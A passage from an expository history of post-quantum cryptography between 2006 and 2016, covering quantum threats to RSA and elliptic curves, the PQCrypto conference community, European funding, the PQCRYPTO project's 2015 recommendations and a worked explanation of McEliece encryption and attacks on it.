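# How post-quantum cryptography grew from a research niche to a standardization program, 2006 to 2016

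## What quantum computers threaten, and what existed to replace it in 2006

Post-quantum cryptography is the design of encryption and digital signatures that run on ordinary computers and resist attack by both quantum and ordinary computers. The field was a small research specialty when its first workshop took place in Leuven, Belgium, in 2006. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards are used worldwide, asked researchers to submit post-quantum algorithms for standardization. Quantum key distribution, a different subject, protects a channel by physical means and needs special hardware at both ends.

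### Public-key cryptography

In symmetric cryptography, the sender and receiver share one secret key. The usual symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Two strangers on the internet don't share a key, so public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys instead. The owner publishes one key and keeps the matching one secret. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner can decrypt it. In key exchange, two parties send each other public values, and each uses the value it receives to compute the same secret. With a digital signature, the owner signs a document with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published key.

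RSA, which dates from the late 1970s, can do the first and last of these jobs. In a toy version, the owner picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a sender cubes it and keeps the remainder on division by 33, which turns 64 into 31. The owner knows the primes, computes (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, and notes that 3 × 7 is one more than 20. Raising to the seventh power therefore undoes the cubing, and 31^7 leaves the remainder 4 on division by 33. Anyone who can factor 33 can do the same. Real RSA uses a product of 2,048 bits or more and adds random padding. It usually carries only a short random key for a symmetric cipher such as AES, which then encrypts the message. Anyone who breaks RSA gets that key and can read the message, however strong AES is.

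Diffie–Hellman key exchange relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find r given a prime p, a base g and the remainder when g^r is divided by p. Elliptic-curve cryptography replaces multiplying remainders with a rule for adding points on a curve. An attacker sees two points, P and Q, and must find how many copies of P add up to Q.

Cryptographers measure the strength of these systems in bits of security, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n steps, as many as trying every n-bit key. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) puts RSA at 112 bits of security with a 2,048-bit modulus and at 128 bits with a 3,072-bit one. An elliptic curve reaches 128 bits with numbers only 256 bits long. These figures all assume that the attacker has an ordinary computer.

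### Shor's algorithm and Grover's algorithm

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found fast quantum algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* turns factoring into the search for a period. To factor 33, the number in the earlier toy key, an attacker picks a random number, say 5. Its successive powers leave remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1 on division by 33, then repeat, so the period r is 10. This means 5^10 − 1 is a multiple of 33. Since it equals (5^5 − 1)(5^5 + 1), each prime factor of 33 must divide one of the two brackets. 5^5 leaves remainder 23, so the brackets leave 22 and 24, whose greatest common divisors with 33 are 11 and 3. The method fails if r is odd or if 33 divides the second bracket. For a product of two different odd primes, it works at least half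 the time, and the attacker can try another number if it fails.

Mathematicians knew this reduction before Shor, and an ordinary computer handles every step of it quickly except the search for r. Shor gave that step to the quantum computer:

- The machine puts one register into a superposition of all exponents from 0 up to a limit q, which is at least the square of the number to be factored.
- It computes the corresponding remainders in a second register. These repeat every r steps.
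- It applies a quantum Fourier transform to the first register. The amplitudes, which are the complex numbers that fix how probable each outcome is, reinforce one another near multiples of q/r and largely cancel elsewhere.
- A measurement then yields, with high probability, a number close to a multiple of q/r, and an ordinary computer works out r from it.

Longer keys are no defence, because the number of quantum steps Shor's algorithm needs grows only a little faster than the square of the key length. In his introduction to the field's first book, *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Bernstein, Buchmann and Dahmen, 2009), Daniel Bernstein calculated that forcing the algorithm to take 2^b steps requires an RSA key of roughly 2^(b/2) bits. At 128 bits of security, ignoring lower-order terms, a single key would exceed two million terabytes.

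A close relative of Shor's factoring algorithm finds discrete logarithms, including on elliptic curves. The quantum resources needed depend mostly on the length of the numbers involved, so elliptic-curve keys, which are shorter, would fall somewhat before RSA keys. Choosing a problem that is harder than factoring for ordinary computers does not help either. Johannes Buchmann and Hugh Williams had built a key exchange on Pell's equation, x² − dy² = 1, as a fallback in case factoring became easy. The best ordinary algorithm for that equation is exponentially slower than the best one for factoring, but a quantum algorithm solved it eight years after Shor's. Sean Hallgren and Ulrich Vollmer describe this history in their chapter of the book that Bernstein and colleagues edited, and trace all these breaks to one kind of hidden repeating structure in commutative groups, which the quantum Fourier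 transform reveals. The same structure made RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography compact and fast.

Symmetric ciphers have no such structure, and the best general attack on them is to search through the keys. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) considers a phone directory of N names in random order. An ordinary computer must look at about N/2 names to find one person, while a quantum computer needs on the order of √N steps. Each step flips the sign of the wanted entry's amplitude and then reflects all amplitudes about their average, which raises the wanted entry's amplitude by about 1/√N. Other researchers had already proved that no quantum search can do much better without information about how the entries are arranged. Finding a k-bit key therefore takes about 2^(k/2) steps, and AES with 256-bit keys keeps 128 bits of security.

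NIST's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) listed AES as needing larger keys and RSA and elliptic curves as "no longer secure". Chen and colleagues thought that doubling symmetric keys might be excessive, given how expensive quantum hardware would be, but warned that better quantum attacks might turn up. They also advised longer outputs for hash functions, which condense a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Koblitz and Menezes saw less need for this, crediting a k-bit hash with k/2 bits of security against both classical and quantum computers. Either way, any repair to symmetric ciphers or hash functions requires only longer keys or outputs. But symmetric ciphers cannot replace public-key systems, because they don't give two strangers a way to establish a shared key.

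### Why the replacement has to come before the machine

Quantum computers threaten encryption earlier than signatures, because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break it. People normally check a signature when they receive it or soon after, so a quantum computer built in 2035 does little harm to a signature checked in 2015. Koblitz and Menezes concluded that anyone with long-lived secrets should move to quantum-resistant encryption or key exchange as soon as possible and could leave signatures for later, though they added that they had not counted the time engineers need to replace the old signature software. The White House has since named the recording of encrypted traffic as a risk in its June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. The National Security Agency (NSA) declared in a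 December 2026 advisory, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data.

Replacement is also slow. By the reckoning of Chen and colleagues, the public-key infrastructure in use in 2016 had taken almost 20 years to deploy. Michele Mosca, a researcher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, combined the two delays in an inequality that he presented in 2013. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone has a large quantum computer. If

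x + y > z,

then some of the data will come into the open too early. An organization can estimate x from its own files, and y, less surely, from past migrations. The value of z was anybody's guess, and the guesses changed a good deal over the years.

Shor wrote that nobody knew how to build a quantum computer, and that small ones might be possible but large ones might run into fundamental difficulties. Many leading experts then thought quantum states were too fragile for long computations. That view became less common in the late 1990s, when theorists showed that error correction allows arbitrarily long computations once the error rate of each operation falls below a fixed threshold. The highest of these thresholds was around one percent, and by 2014 experiments with trapped ions and with superconducting circuits had achieved error rates nominally below it, though with only a few quantum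 bits. Chen and colleagues expected an attack on real keys to need thousands of error-corrected quantum bits, which might require hundreds of thousands or millions of physical ones.

Two forecasts from these years were particularly influential. At the field's 2014 conference in Waterloo, the physicist Matteo Mariantoni estimated that a machine able to break 2,000-bit RSA in hours could exist by 2030, for about a billion dollars. NIST repeated his estimate in its 2016 report as grounds for "a serious long-term threat". In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) called large quantum computers a medium-term threat and estimated the probability that 2,048-bit RSA would be broken. Koblitz and Menezes cite his note for the forecast they heard most often from corporate users of cryptography, a 50% chance of a practical quantum computer within 15 years, or by about 2030.

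They took that to be the early end of the range, because people who build quantum computers have an interest in optimism. Sceptics could also point out that the only numbers anyone had factored with Shor's method were 15 and 21, in simplified versions that required knowing the answer beforehand. Most specialists thought this a poor yardstick and watched error rates and the lifetime of quantum states instead. The security writer Bruce Schneier had guessed 30 to 40 years. In August 2015, after the NSA announced its own plans to move, Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, withdrew the guess and deferred to the agency, which shows how little some of these numbers rested on. (NIST's current guidance happens to settle on the same year as Mariantoni: it deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.)

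Suppose that a hospital in 2015 had to keep its records secret for 10 years, that migration would take 20 years, as the earlier build-out did, and that the machine would arrive in 15. Then x + y is 30, twice z. The migration ends in 2035 but the machine appears in 2030, so any record the hospital sends under the old system after 2020 can become readable before its 10 years are up. Between 2030 and 2035 the old system protects nothing, and forged signatures become a danger as well. To keep every record secret for the full 10 years, the hospital would have to finish migrating in 5 years. If z is instead 35, the middle of Schneier's abandoned range, the hospital has 5 years to spare.

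The 20-year figure may be too pessimistic, since it describes building an infrastructure from nothing, and swapping algorithms inside an existing one could go faster. But y begins only when there is something to migrate to, so the years spent designing and testing a replacement must be added. The inequality is useful in practice because applying it doesn't require predicting exactly when a large machine will arrive. With x + y at 30 years, waiting is safe only for someone confident that no such machine will appear within that time, and by 2015 few people close to the hardware would have said so.

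### The candidates that already existed

Quantum computers do not break every public-key system. Cryptographers sort the candidates for resisting them into five main families, by the mathematics on which they rest:

- Code-based encryption, which Robert McEliece proposed in 1978, relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a message without knowing the hidden structure of the error-correcting code.
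- Hash-based signatures need nothing more than a good hash function, and the classic design is Ralph Merkle's of 1979, which extended a one-message signature by Leslie Lamport and Whitfield Diffie.
- Multivariate schemes, which Tsutomu Matsumoto and Hideki Imai pioneered in the 1980s, rely on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations in many unknowns at once.
- Lattice-based schemes rely on problems such as finding short vectors in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions, and the best known early example is NTRU, which Jeffrey Hoffstein, Jill Pipher and Joseph Silverman published in 1998.
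- Isogeny-based schemes rely on the difficulty of finding a particular kind of map between two elliptic curves. They came to prominence later than the rest: the 2009 book has no chapter on them, and Koblitz and Menezes refer the reader to a paper of 2014.

The first three of these predate Shor's algorithm, McEliece's system by 16 years and Merkle's by 15. McEliece's and Merkle's schemes came out of the general search for public-key systems that followed the invention of the idea in the 1970s, and people chose RSA over them mainly because it was more convenient. At 128 bits of security, an RSA key has a few thousand bits, while a McEliece key has closer to a million. So in 2006 researchers already had a stock of neglected designs, a few of which had been public for almost three decades.

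A scheme's age alone was little evidence of its security. The knapsack encryption of Merkle and Martin Hellman belongs to the same generation, and cryptanalysts, the people who look for attacks, found every usable version easy to break. McEliece's encryption and Merkle's signatures were more credible because others had tried to break them and failed. There was less evidence about resistance to quantum attack. Hallgren and Vollmer listed McEliece, NTRU and other lattice-based encryption as "not broken yet", and noted that one lattice problem is related to a non-commutative version of the hidden structure that makes RSA vulnerable to quantum computers. In ten years of work on that version, researchers had mostly learned about the limits of quantum computers, which was encouraging but did not prove the encryption secure.

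Bernstein asked why, if McEliece's system works, people shouldn't keep using RSA and switch when someone announces a quantum computer. He answered that the replacements were not yet efficient, trusted or usable enough. Google's main page at the time redirected visitors who asked for an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one, apparently because even existing cryptography was too demanding to run, and most post-quantum systems were bulkier. Newer, smaller variants might fit, but they had received little scrutiny, and he thought some might be broken as soon as a cryptanalyst took the time to look. RSA had needed many years to grow from a mathematical trick into a safe product, and one widely used padding standard was broken along the way, in 1998. He conceded that nobody might ever build a quantum computer. Hallgren and Vollmer, asking what it would take for people to switch, wanted good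 evidence that a new system would stand "even after another decade or two of research". In 2006 only a handful of people were doing that research.

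## The conferences and public grants that built the community

Daniel Bernstein coined the term "post-quantum cryptography" in 2003, according to Lange (2016) in *Standardization of post-quantum cryptography*. The cryptographer Tanja Lange later started PQCrypto, the field's workshop series. In their 2018 talk *The year in post-quantum crypto*, Bernstein and Lange describe 2005 to 2015 as ten years of motivating people to work on the subject. Lange summarizes their message in those years as "The end is nigh, please invest in post-quantum cryptography" (transcript on Amara). Grant records support their account that people were slow to invest, since the first large sums for the field date from 2015.

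### The first workshop

The organizers of PQCrypto 2006 announced the workshop in 2005. In their notice, which is still on the workshop's website, they asked whether anyone would build large quantum computers and how these would affect cryptography. They listed four systems that cryptographers conjectured to be safe: Merkle's hash-based signatures, NTRU, McEliece's encryption and HFE, a multivariate scheme. They also asked which of these were really secure, and how efficient they were in theory and in practice. A quantum-computing blogger shared the notice that September under the misspelt heading *Post Quantum Crytopgraphy* (2005), and told cryptographers to prepare because quantum computers were coming, though "maybe not so fast".

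An early flyer, *PQCrypto 2006*, lists twelve names without giving their roles, including Bernstein, Lange, Johannes Buchmann, the lattice specialist Phong Nguyen, and Joseph Silverman, a co-inventor of NTRU. The Katholieke Universiteit Leuven hosted the meeting from 23 to 26 May 2006. Wolf (2006) pointed out in *PQCrypto*, a last call for registrations, that those dates fell right before Eurocrypt, a major annual cryptography conference, so people could attend both on one trip. Early registration cost 160 euros. The organizers offered stipends to doctoral students and recent postdocs, but only those from the EU and associated states, a restriction typical of European funding.

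The Leuven organizers asked for an abstract of at most 20 pages and gave participants a record of the accepted papers, but they published no formal proceedings and left authors free to submit the same work to other conferences. Cryptography conferences generally refuse papers that have already appeared elsewhere, so formal proceedings would have made it hard for authors to present a good result at this little-known meeting and then publish it at another conference.

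The seven invited talks amounted to a short course. The physicist Lieven Vandersypen opened on the Tuesday evening with "Can quantum computers be built?". Sean Hallgren and Oded Regev covered quantum algorithms, and Regev focused on attempts to solve lattice problems with them, because he considered lattices among the best candidates for post-quantum cryptography. The other four speakers each covered one family of cryptographic schemes, and nobody spoke on isogenies. Michael Szydlo spoke on hash-based signatures, Jacques Stern on multivariate schemes, Nguyen on lattices and Nicolas Sendrier on codes.

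The 13 contributed talks are a better guide to what people were working on, and their balance was quite different:

- Eight dealt with multivariate schemes or with ways of solving the systems of equations behind them. They included an attack on a scheme that its designers had presented only that year.
- Two dealt with NTRU and its lattices.
- One presented candidates for functions that even a quantum computer cannot invert.
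- One proposed encryption using algebraic surfaces.
- One improved a system whose original design needed a quantum computer to generate the keys, so that an ordinary PC could do it in under two hours.

None of the 13 was about codes or hash-based signatures, although these families had the longest record of surviving attacks. The count doesn't represent the field well, however, because Jintai Ding and Christopher Wolf, who both worked on multivariate schemes and were named on the flyer, gave five of the eight multivariate talks between them. Few people were involved. Seventeen speakers gave all 20 talks, and eight of the twelve people on the flyer took turns chairing the sessions.

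### From a workshop to a conference series

The idea of a book came up during a coffee break at Leuven. The resulting volume, edited by Bernstein and colleagues and published in 2009, has an introduction by Bernstein and five chapters, on quantum computing and on hash-based, code-based, lattice-based and multivariate cryptography. Each of the five chapters has a Leuven speaker among its authors. The editors hoped the book would encourage "many more scientists to join us". Until then, a student who wanted to enter the field had to collect definitions, attacks and open problems from thirty years of scattered papers. Bernstein also described a division of labour in which newcomers could find a place: cryptographers design systems, cryptanalysts break some of them, and implementers look for the smallest and fastest of the unbroken ones. Alongside the book, Bernstein and Lange's survey website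 offered a bibliography for each of the four families and a list of challenges for cryptanalysts.

The second workshop, held in Cincinnati in October 2008, was the first with published proceedings, a Springer volume of 15 papers edited by Buchmann and Ding. Codes and hash-based signatures now had their share of the program. The contents listed in the dblp computer science bibliography under *PQCrypto 2008* include a paper by Bernstein, Lange and Christiane Peters on attacking and defending McEliece's system, another by Bhaskar Biswas and Sendrier on implementing it, and work by Buchmann, Erik Dahmen and Michael Schneider on Merkle's hash trees. Sendrier and Buchmann had both been at Leuven, so the change probably came more from existing participants having somewhere to publish than from new people joining.

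Meetings followed in Darmstadt in May 2010, Taipei in late 2011 and Limoges in June 2013, and dblp lists a Springer volume for each. The editors came from different specialties. Sendrier, who edited the 2010 volume, worked on codes, and Bo-Yin Yang, who edited the 2011 volume, worked on multivariate schemes.

PQCrypto's proceedings mattered to this small field mainly because specialists refereed the papers. An author who sends a paper on error-correcting codes to a general cryptography conference has to persuade the referees that the problem is worth solving before they look at the solution. PQCrypto's referees already accepted that the problem mattered, and they knew the earlier attacks. By 2014 they could also be selective, accepting 16 of 37 submissions for the Waterloo meeting, according to the description of Mosca's volume of the proceedings. Specialists who have all invested in the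 same systems may go easy on one another, but PQCrypto's program included attacks from the first meeting.

It was harder to recruit the researchers best able to attack the new systems. In November 2012 the Lorentz Center, a workshop venue in Leiden in the Netherlands, held a week-long meeting for cryptographers and researchers in quantum algorithms. Its announcement, *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Algorithms*, could say only that a community "has started to form", six years after the Leuven workshop. Quantum-algorithm researchers had found the attacks on RSA and elliptic curves, but only some of them had begun to study the proposed replacements. The organizers admitted that experts had not yet seriously tested whether most of the systems called "post-quantum" could withstand quantum attacks.

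They planned to build the week around a shared list of open problems. Each invited speaker was to bring unsolved questions, the participants would draw up a list on the Monday, and much of the remaining time was for joint work. The organizers suggested four questions to start with:

- What exactly does a quantum attack on each post-quantum system cost?
- Do the results on how lattices resist quantum attack extend to the special lattices in fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data?
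- For some lattice problems, mathematicians can prove that random instances are as hard as the worst ones. Can they do the same for codes?
- How can engineers protect these systems against side-channel attacks, which exploit physical leaks such as a device's power consumption?

The first question is the most basic of the four, because without an answer nobody can choose key sizes with confidence. Specialists also met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for seminars on quantum cryptanalysis in 2011, 2013 and 2015. Yet in 2016 Chen and colleagues described the understanding of quantum cryptanalysis as "rather limited" and said more research was urgently needed. Conferences could bring together the designers of these systems much more easily than the people best placed to attack them with a quantum computer.

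Michele Mosca was among the researchers who came to post-quantum cryptography from quantum research. The Taipei program, *Accepted Papers*, lists him as co-author of a paper on quantum cryptography, and three years later he chaired the program committee at Waterloo. University of Waterloo's *PQCrypto 2014* (2014) reports that 125 cryptographers attended that conference and 99 graduate students and researchers attended the two-day summer school before it. According to a notice in ILLC's *News and Events*, the school surveyed the main approaches for students and for anyone interested in designing, testing or deploying post-quantum systems. Recordings of the lectures went online.

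According to PQCrypto 2016's *The Seventh International Conference on Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the seventh meeting, in Fukuoka in February 2016, had its own winter school and was held in co-operation with the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body in the subject. Lange put attendance at more than 200. NIST officials announced their plans for a standard at the meeting.

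These figures give a rough idea of the community's growth, from 17 speakers in 2006 to 125 participants at Waterloo in 2014 and over 200 at Fukuoka in 2016. The participant counts overstate the number of people doing the research, since many came to learn or to keep an eye on the subject. The NSA's announcement of August 2015 probably also brought newcomers to Fukuoka, so the Waterloo figure is the better estimate of the still small community that researchers had built themselves.

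### Public money before and after 2015

Before 2015, most of the European money that reached these researchers was for cryptography in general. The largest grants went to ECRYPT, a research network that started in 2004, and its successor, ECRYPT II. Institutions in Leuven coordinated both. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, ECRYPT brought together 32 organizations in five virtual labs. The labs covered symmetric algorithms, public-key algorithms, protocols, implementation and watermarking (hiding information in digital media). About 250 researchers took part. The network was to hold joint workshops, exchange researchers and students, and develop common tools.

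ECRYPT II ran for 54 months from August 2008, with 11 core partners and more than 20 associated members, and the EU paid €3 million of its €4.1 million cost. Neither network's stated objective mentions quantum computers. Both refer to the "gradual erosion" of the mathematical problems behind cryptography, which could equally describe ordinary progress in factoring. CORDIS lists three labs for ECRYPT II, one of which handled both public-key algorithms and protocols. If the labs split the EU money equally, that lab had €1 million over four and a half years, or about €220,000 a year for the whole of Europe, and post-quantum research must have received far less than that.

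Grants specifically for post-quantum topics were small. One project, HIPERLATCRYP, which judging by its name dealt with lattice cryptography, received €100,000 from the EU over four years from October 2010, according to CORDIS's *Deciphering the path to unbreakable ciphers*. The list of projects on *Tanja Lange's homepage* shows how the field's organizers were funded. Its entries from before 2015 include both ECRYPT networks and grants for computer-aided cryptographic engineering, digital signatures, pairings on elliptic curves, and identifying computers by the physical quirks of their components. None of these has "post-quantum" in its title.

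National grants and university salaries would raise the total, and some relevant work had other motives altogether. Chen and colleagues note that researchers returned to lattices partly because of new applications such as fully homomorphic encryption. A grant for computing on encrypted data could therefore improve the understanding of lattices without anyone intending to prepare for quantum computers. This makes the post-quantum share of earlier spending impossible to calculate precisely. The change in earmarked EU money is clear enough, though:

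| Project | Dates | EU contribution | Average per year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRYPT II | August 2008 to January 2013 | €3,000,000 | €667,000 | Cryptology in general |
| HIPERLATCRYP | October 2010 to September 2014 | €100,000 | €25,000 | Apparently lattice cryptography |
| SAFEcrypto | January 2015 to December 2018 | €3,266,927 | €817,000 | Lattice-based schemes |
| PQCRYPTO | March 2015 to February 2018 | €3,851,791 | €1,284,000 | Post-quantum cryptography in general |

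The two later projects together received €7.1 million. They came from a 2014 call for proposals that, according to Lange, named post-quantum cryptography as a topic. Both were running before August 2015, so the NSA's statement that month cannot have prompted them.

PQCRYPTO had 11 partners. TU Eindhoven coordinated the project and Lange led it. PQCRYPTO's *Post-quantum cryptography for long-term security* (2015) lists research institutions in the Netherlands, Denmark, France, Belgium, Germany, Israel and Taiwan, as well as the chip maker NXP and the German printing company Bundesdruckerei. The project's application, quoted on CORDIS, described alternatives to RSA and elliptic curves as "far less visible in research and unheard of in practice". The partners divided the technical work into cryptography for small devices, the internet and the cloud. Bernstein led the internet part and Sendrier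 the cloud part. Both had been on the program at Leuven nine years earlier.

Queen's University Belfast coordinated SAFEcrypto, which focused on lattices and engineering. According to CORDIS, the project aimed to match the chip area of existing RSA and elliptic-curve hardware while running ten times as fast in real-time applications, or using a fifth of the energy in small devices. The partners also promised demonstrations in three practical case studies and the first study of how to protect lattice-based implementations against physical attacks, a topic close to one of the questions on the Lorentz Center's list.

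In Japan, the main support came from the Crypto-Math project under CREST, a national scheme for team research. Chen and colleagues list it with the two EU projects as the most notable public support for the field, but they give no budget and mention no similar American grant.

### What PQCRYPTO recommended in 2015

In its first year PQCRYPTO published initial recommendations by 17 researchers from seven countries, as PQCRYPTO's *Press releases* records. The authors wanted to tell people with long-lived secrets what they could use at once. Lange sets out the choices:

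- **Symmetric encryption:** AES or the cipher Salsa20, each with a 256-bit key.
- **Symmetric authentication:** GCM or Poly1305, two methods of detecting tampering whose guarantees do not depend on the attacker's computing power.
- **Public-key encryption:** McEliece's system with a code of length 6,960 and dimension 5,413 that corrects 119 errors.
- **Signatures:** the hash-based schemes XMSS and SPHINCS-256.

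The recommendations put security ahead of convenience. In compact form, the recommended McEliece public key is a table of bits whose sides are the code's dimension (5,413) and its length minus its dimension (1,547), which comes to about one megabyte. That is about 2,700 times the size of an RSA key at 128 bits of security, which takes up 384 bytes. Lange conceded that the systems they could recommend were "big and slow". More compact schemes, including a version of NTRU and a code-based system with extra structure, were still under evaluation, and the list contained no lattice-based schemes. Some of the recommended designs, including SPHINCS-256, came from the authors, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

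Lange presented the recommendations as a way to resolve a dispute over timing. One side wanted standards immediately, because companies take years to deploy cryptography and many wait for a standard before they start. The other side wanted to wait, because the available systems were unsatisfactory, research would soon produce better ones, and a system is hard to replace once it is in use. But waiting would not protect users whose traffic an eavesdropper was already recording. Lange proposed recommending very conservative systems immediately and standardizing later. Users who cared enough would accept the large keys and gladly switch to smaller ones afterwards. She added that standardization takes so long that work on it should begin at once.

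NIST was more cautious in April 2016. Chen and colleagues wrote that McEliece's system had remained unbroken since 1978, but they said that every candidate except hash-based signatures needed more research before anyone could recommend it. The two groups had much the same evidence about McEliece, and their disagreement probably came mostly from their different roles. A research project can advise the few users who are willing to accept the drawbacks of a cautious choice, whereas a standards agency has to consider everyone who will be obliged to follow its choice.

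### Industry and officials

In 2013 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include equipment makers and network operators, began a series of workshops on post-quantum cryptography under the name "quantum-safe cryptography", and it had held three by April 2016. ETSI ran them with the Institute for Quantum Computing at Waterloo, so Mosca's university hosted the academic conference and co-organized the industrial workshops. The ETSI audience was valuable because a new algorithm is of little use until the people who maintain protocols and build equipment add support for it.

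The conferences and projects made experts easy for officials to find. In 2005, a standards agency that wanted advice on McEliece's system would have had to work out from old papers who was still interested in it. Ten years later, it could consult the PQCrypto program committees or the partner list of an EU project. NIST's first workshop on the subject, in April 2015, drew over 140 people from government, industry and academia. Lange spoke there on 3 April, and her slides, *PQCRYPTO project in the EU* (Lange 2015), name the leaders of each technical work package. The talk was the project's first public presentation, according to TU Eindhoven's *Tanja Lange leads multi-million Euro project to protect data against quantum computers*. American officials therefore heard about Europe's main post-quantum grant from its leader, a month after it started and four months before the NSA's announcement.

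PQCRYPTO's *Post-quantum cryptography for long-term security* lists later talks to standards bodies, including one by Lange to the security committee of the International Organization for Standardization and one by Andreas Hülsing, a designer of hash-based signatures, at ETSI's fourth workshop in Toronto in September 2016. NIST issued its call for algorithms three months after the workshop.

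## Code-based encryption and hash-based signatures

The public-key systems that PQCRYPTO recommended in 2015 all go back to ideas from the 1970s. Between 2006 and 2016, researchers worked on how large the keys must be, how fast the software can run, and how to prevent careless use from revealing secrets, but they hardly changed the underlying ideas.

### How McEliece's encryption works

Error-correcting codes add redundant bits to data so that the receiver can find and undo errors from a noisy channel. Some codes have a pattern that makes this fast, but nobody knows a fast method for a long code without a visible pattern. In McEliece's system, the owner of the key picks a code with a fast decoder and publishes a description of it that looks random. Senders add errors on purpose, and only the owner can remove them.

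A code with strings of seven bits is enough to show the steps. The owner labels the seven positions 5, 2, 7, 1, 6, 3 and 4, and keeps the labels secret. A string belongs to the code if the labels of its ones, written in binary and added without carrying, come to zero. Sixteen of the 128 possible strings pass this test. The owner publishes four of them, from which anyone can make all 16 by adding rows without carrying:

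```
1100011
1101100
0011100
0111001
```

This table is the public key, and mathematicians call it a generator matrix. Encryption and decryption then go as follows:

1. To send the message 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth rows and gets 1000110.
2. The sender flips one bit, say the third, and transmits 1010110.
3. The owner looks up the labels of the ones, which are 5, 7, 6 and 3, or 101, 111, 110 and 011 in binary. Without carries they add up to 111, which is 7. The third position has the label 7, so the owner flips that bit back.
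4. The owner works out which rows add up to 1000110 and recovers 1011.

The third step works because the labels added up to zero before the sender flipped the bit, so the new sum must be the label of the flipped position.

An eavesdropper could break this toy example by trying all seven positions. In 1978 McEliece proposed 1,024-bit strings that carry 524-bit messages and contain 50 errors. There are about 2^284 ways to choose the error positions, too many to try. He used binary Goppa codes. Their labels come from a number system with 1,024 elements, and a secret polynomial determines how the decoder combines them. There are about 10^149 suitable polynomials, which is also too many to try.

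Encryption takes little computation, since the sender only adds rows of the public key. According to *LDPC codes in the McEliece cryptosystem* (2007), the original system can be two or three orders of magnitude faster than RSA, but people rarely considered it for practical use because of its large keys and long ciphertexts. Only about half of the bits in a 1978 ciphertext carry the message. The public key has 524 rows of 1,024 bits. The owner can choose the rows so that the first 524 columns follow a fixed pattern and need no storage. The remaining columns still take up 262,000 bits, or about 33 kilobytes, which was a lot for the computers of 1978.

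### Information-set decoding and the 2008 attack

An eavesdropper can try to recover the secret polynomial and labels from the public key, or can treat the code as random and look for the errors in a single ciphertext. Attacks on single ciphertexts have always required much less computation. The main method, information-set decoding, goes back to an idea that Eugene Prange published in 1962, well before the McEliece system existed.

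In the toy example, the attacker picks four of the seven positions and hopes that the sender flipped none of them. Suppose the attacker picks positions 1, 2, 4 and 7, where the ciphertext has the bits 1, 0, 0 and 0. Four correct bits are enough to solve for a four-bit message, and the solution is 1011. To check it, the attacker encrypts 1011 without errors and finds that the result differs from the ciphertext in only one place. If the chosen positions had included the flipped bit, the check would have failed and the attacker would have picked again.

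With McEliece's original parameters, the attacker needs 524 positions that contain none of the 50 errors. About one choice in 2^54 works, and each try involves solving a large system of equations. Later versions of the attack accept a few errors among the chosen positions. Jacques Stern's 1989 version splits the positions into two halves, lists the effects of a few errors in each half, and looks for matches between the two lists. Pairing entries from two short lists covers a very large number of combinations, so each try tests far more error patterns with little extra computation. Classic McEliece (2018), which describes a later version of the system, counts more than 30 papers on attacks of this kind in 40 years.

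At the 2008 workshop in Cincinnati, Bernstein, Lange and Peters presented an improved version of Stern's attack that was fast enough to run (*Attacking and defending the McEliece cryptosystem*, 2008). They estimated that breaking McEliece's 1978 parameters would take about 2^60 processor cycles, or 1,400 days on one quad-core processor and a week on 200 of them. They then ran the attack on machines in Europe, Taiwan and the United States. It decrypted a challenge ciphertext after 8,000 core-days, and the computer that found the answer was in Ireland (Lange, *McEliece original system broken*, 2008).

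The university's press release was headlined "Cryptographers crack internet encryption of the future", which overstated the result. The attack recovered one message but not the secret key, so an attacker would have to repeat the whole computation for the next message. It also applied only to a 30-year-old key size. Lange pointed out that one PC could break RSA at the key size in its original paper in three weeks, and nobody had given up RSA for that reason.

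The second half of the 2008 paper was more useful to anyone who wanted to deploy the system, because it gave new parameters for standard levels of security. Bernstein and colleagues no longer required the length of the code to be a power of two, which let them fit the key more closely to the target. They also took account of a new decoding method for Goppa codes that corrects an error or two more than the usual one. Senders can then add those extra errors, which makes the attack harder without enlarging the key. The table sets the new parameters beside those of 1978, with every key in compact form:

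| Security in bits | Length | Dimension | Errors the usual decoder corrects | Compact public key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 60 (1978 parameters) | 1,024 | 524 | 50 | 33 kilobytes |
| 80 | 1,632 | 1,269 | 33 | 58 kilobytes |
| 128 | 2,960 | 2,288 | 56 | 192 kilobytes |
| 256 | 6,624 | 5,129 | 115 | 958 kilobytes |
| above 256 | 6,960 | 5,413 | 119 | 1,047 kilobytes |

Going from 128 to 256 bits of security makes the key five times as large. The last row gives the most secure code whose key fits into 2^20 bytes, and PQCRYPTO recommended it seven years later. These security levels assume attacks by ordinary computers. With Grover's algorithm, a quantum computer could find a good choice of positions in roughly the square root of the number of tries, though each try would still take about as much computation. A user who wants 128 bits of security against quantum computers therefore has reason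 to prefer a key near the bottom of the table.

Parameters like these are only as reliable as the estimate of the best attack, which has held up well. Bernstein (2023), in *Solving the length-1347 McEliece challenge*, set a record on a public series of test problems by running the software from 2008 unchanged. On one of the smaller problems, that software took 31.56 days on average, while a program that other researchers published in 2022 took 37.47 days on the same processors. Bernstein helped design Classic McEliece and is hardly neutral, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

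### Decryption without leaks, and smaller keys

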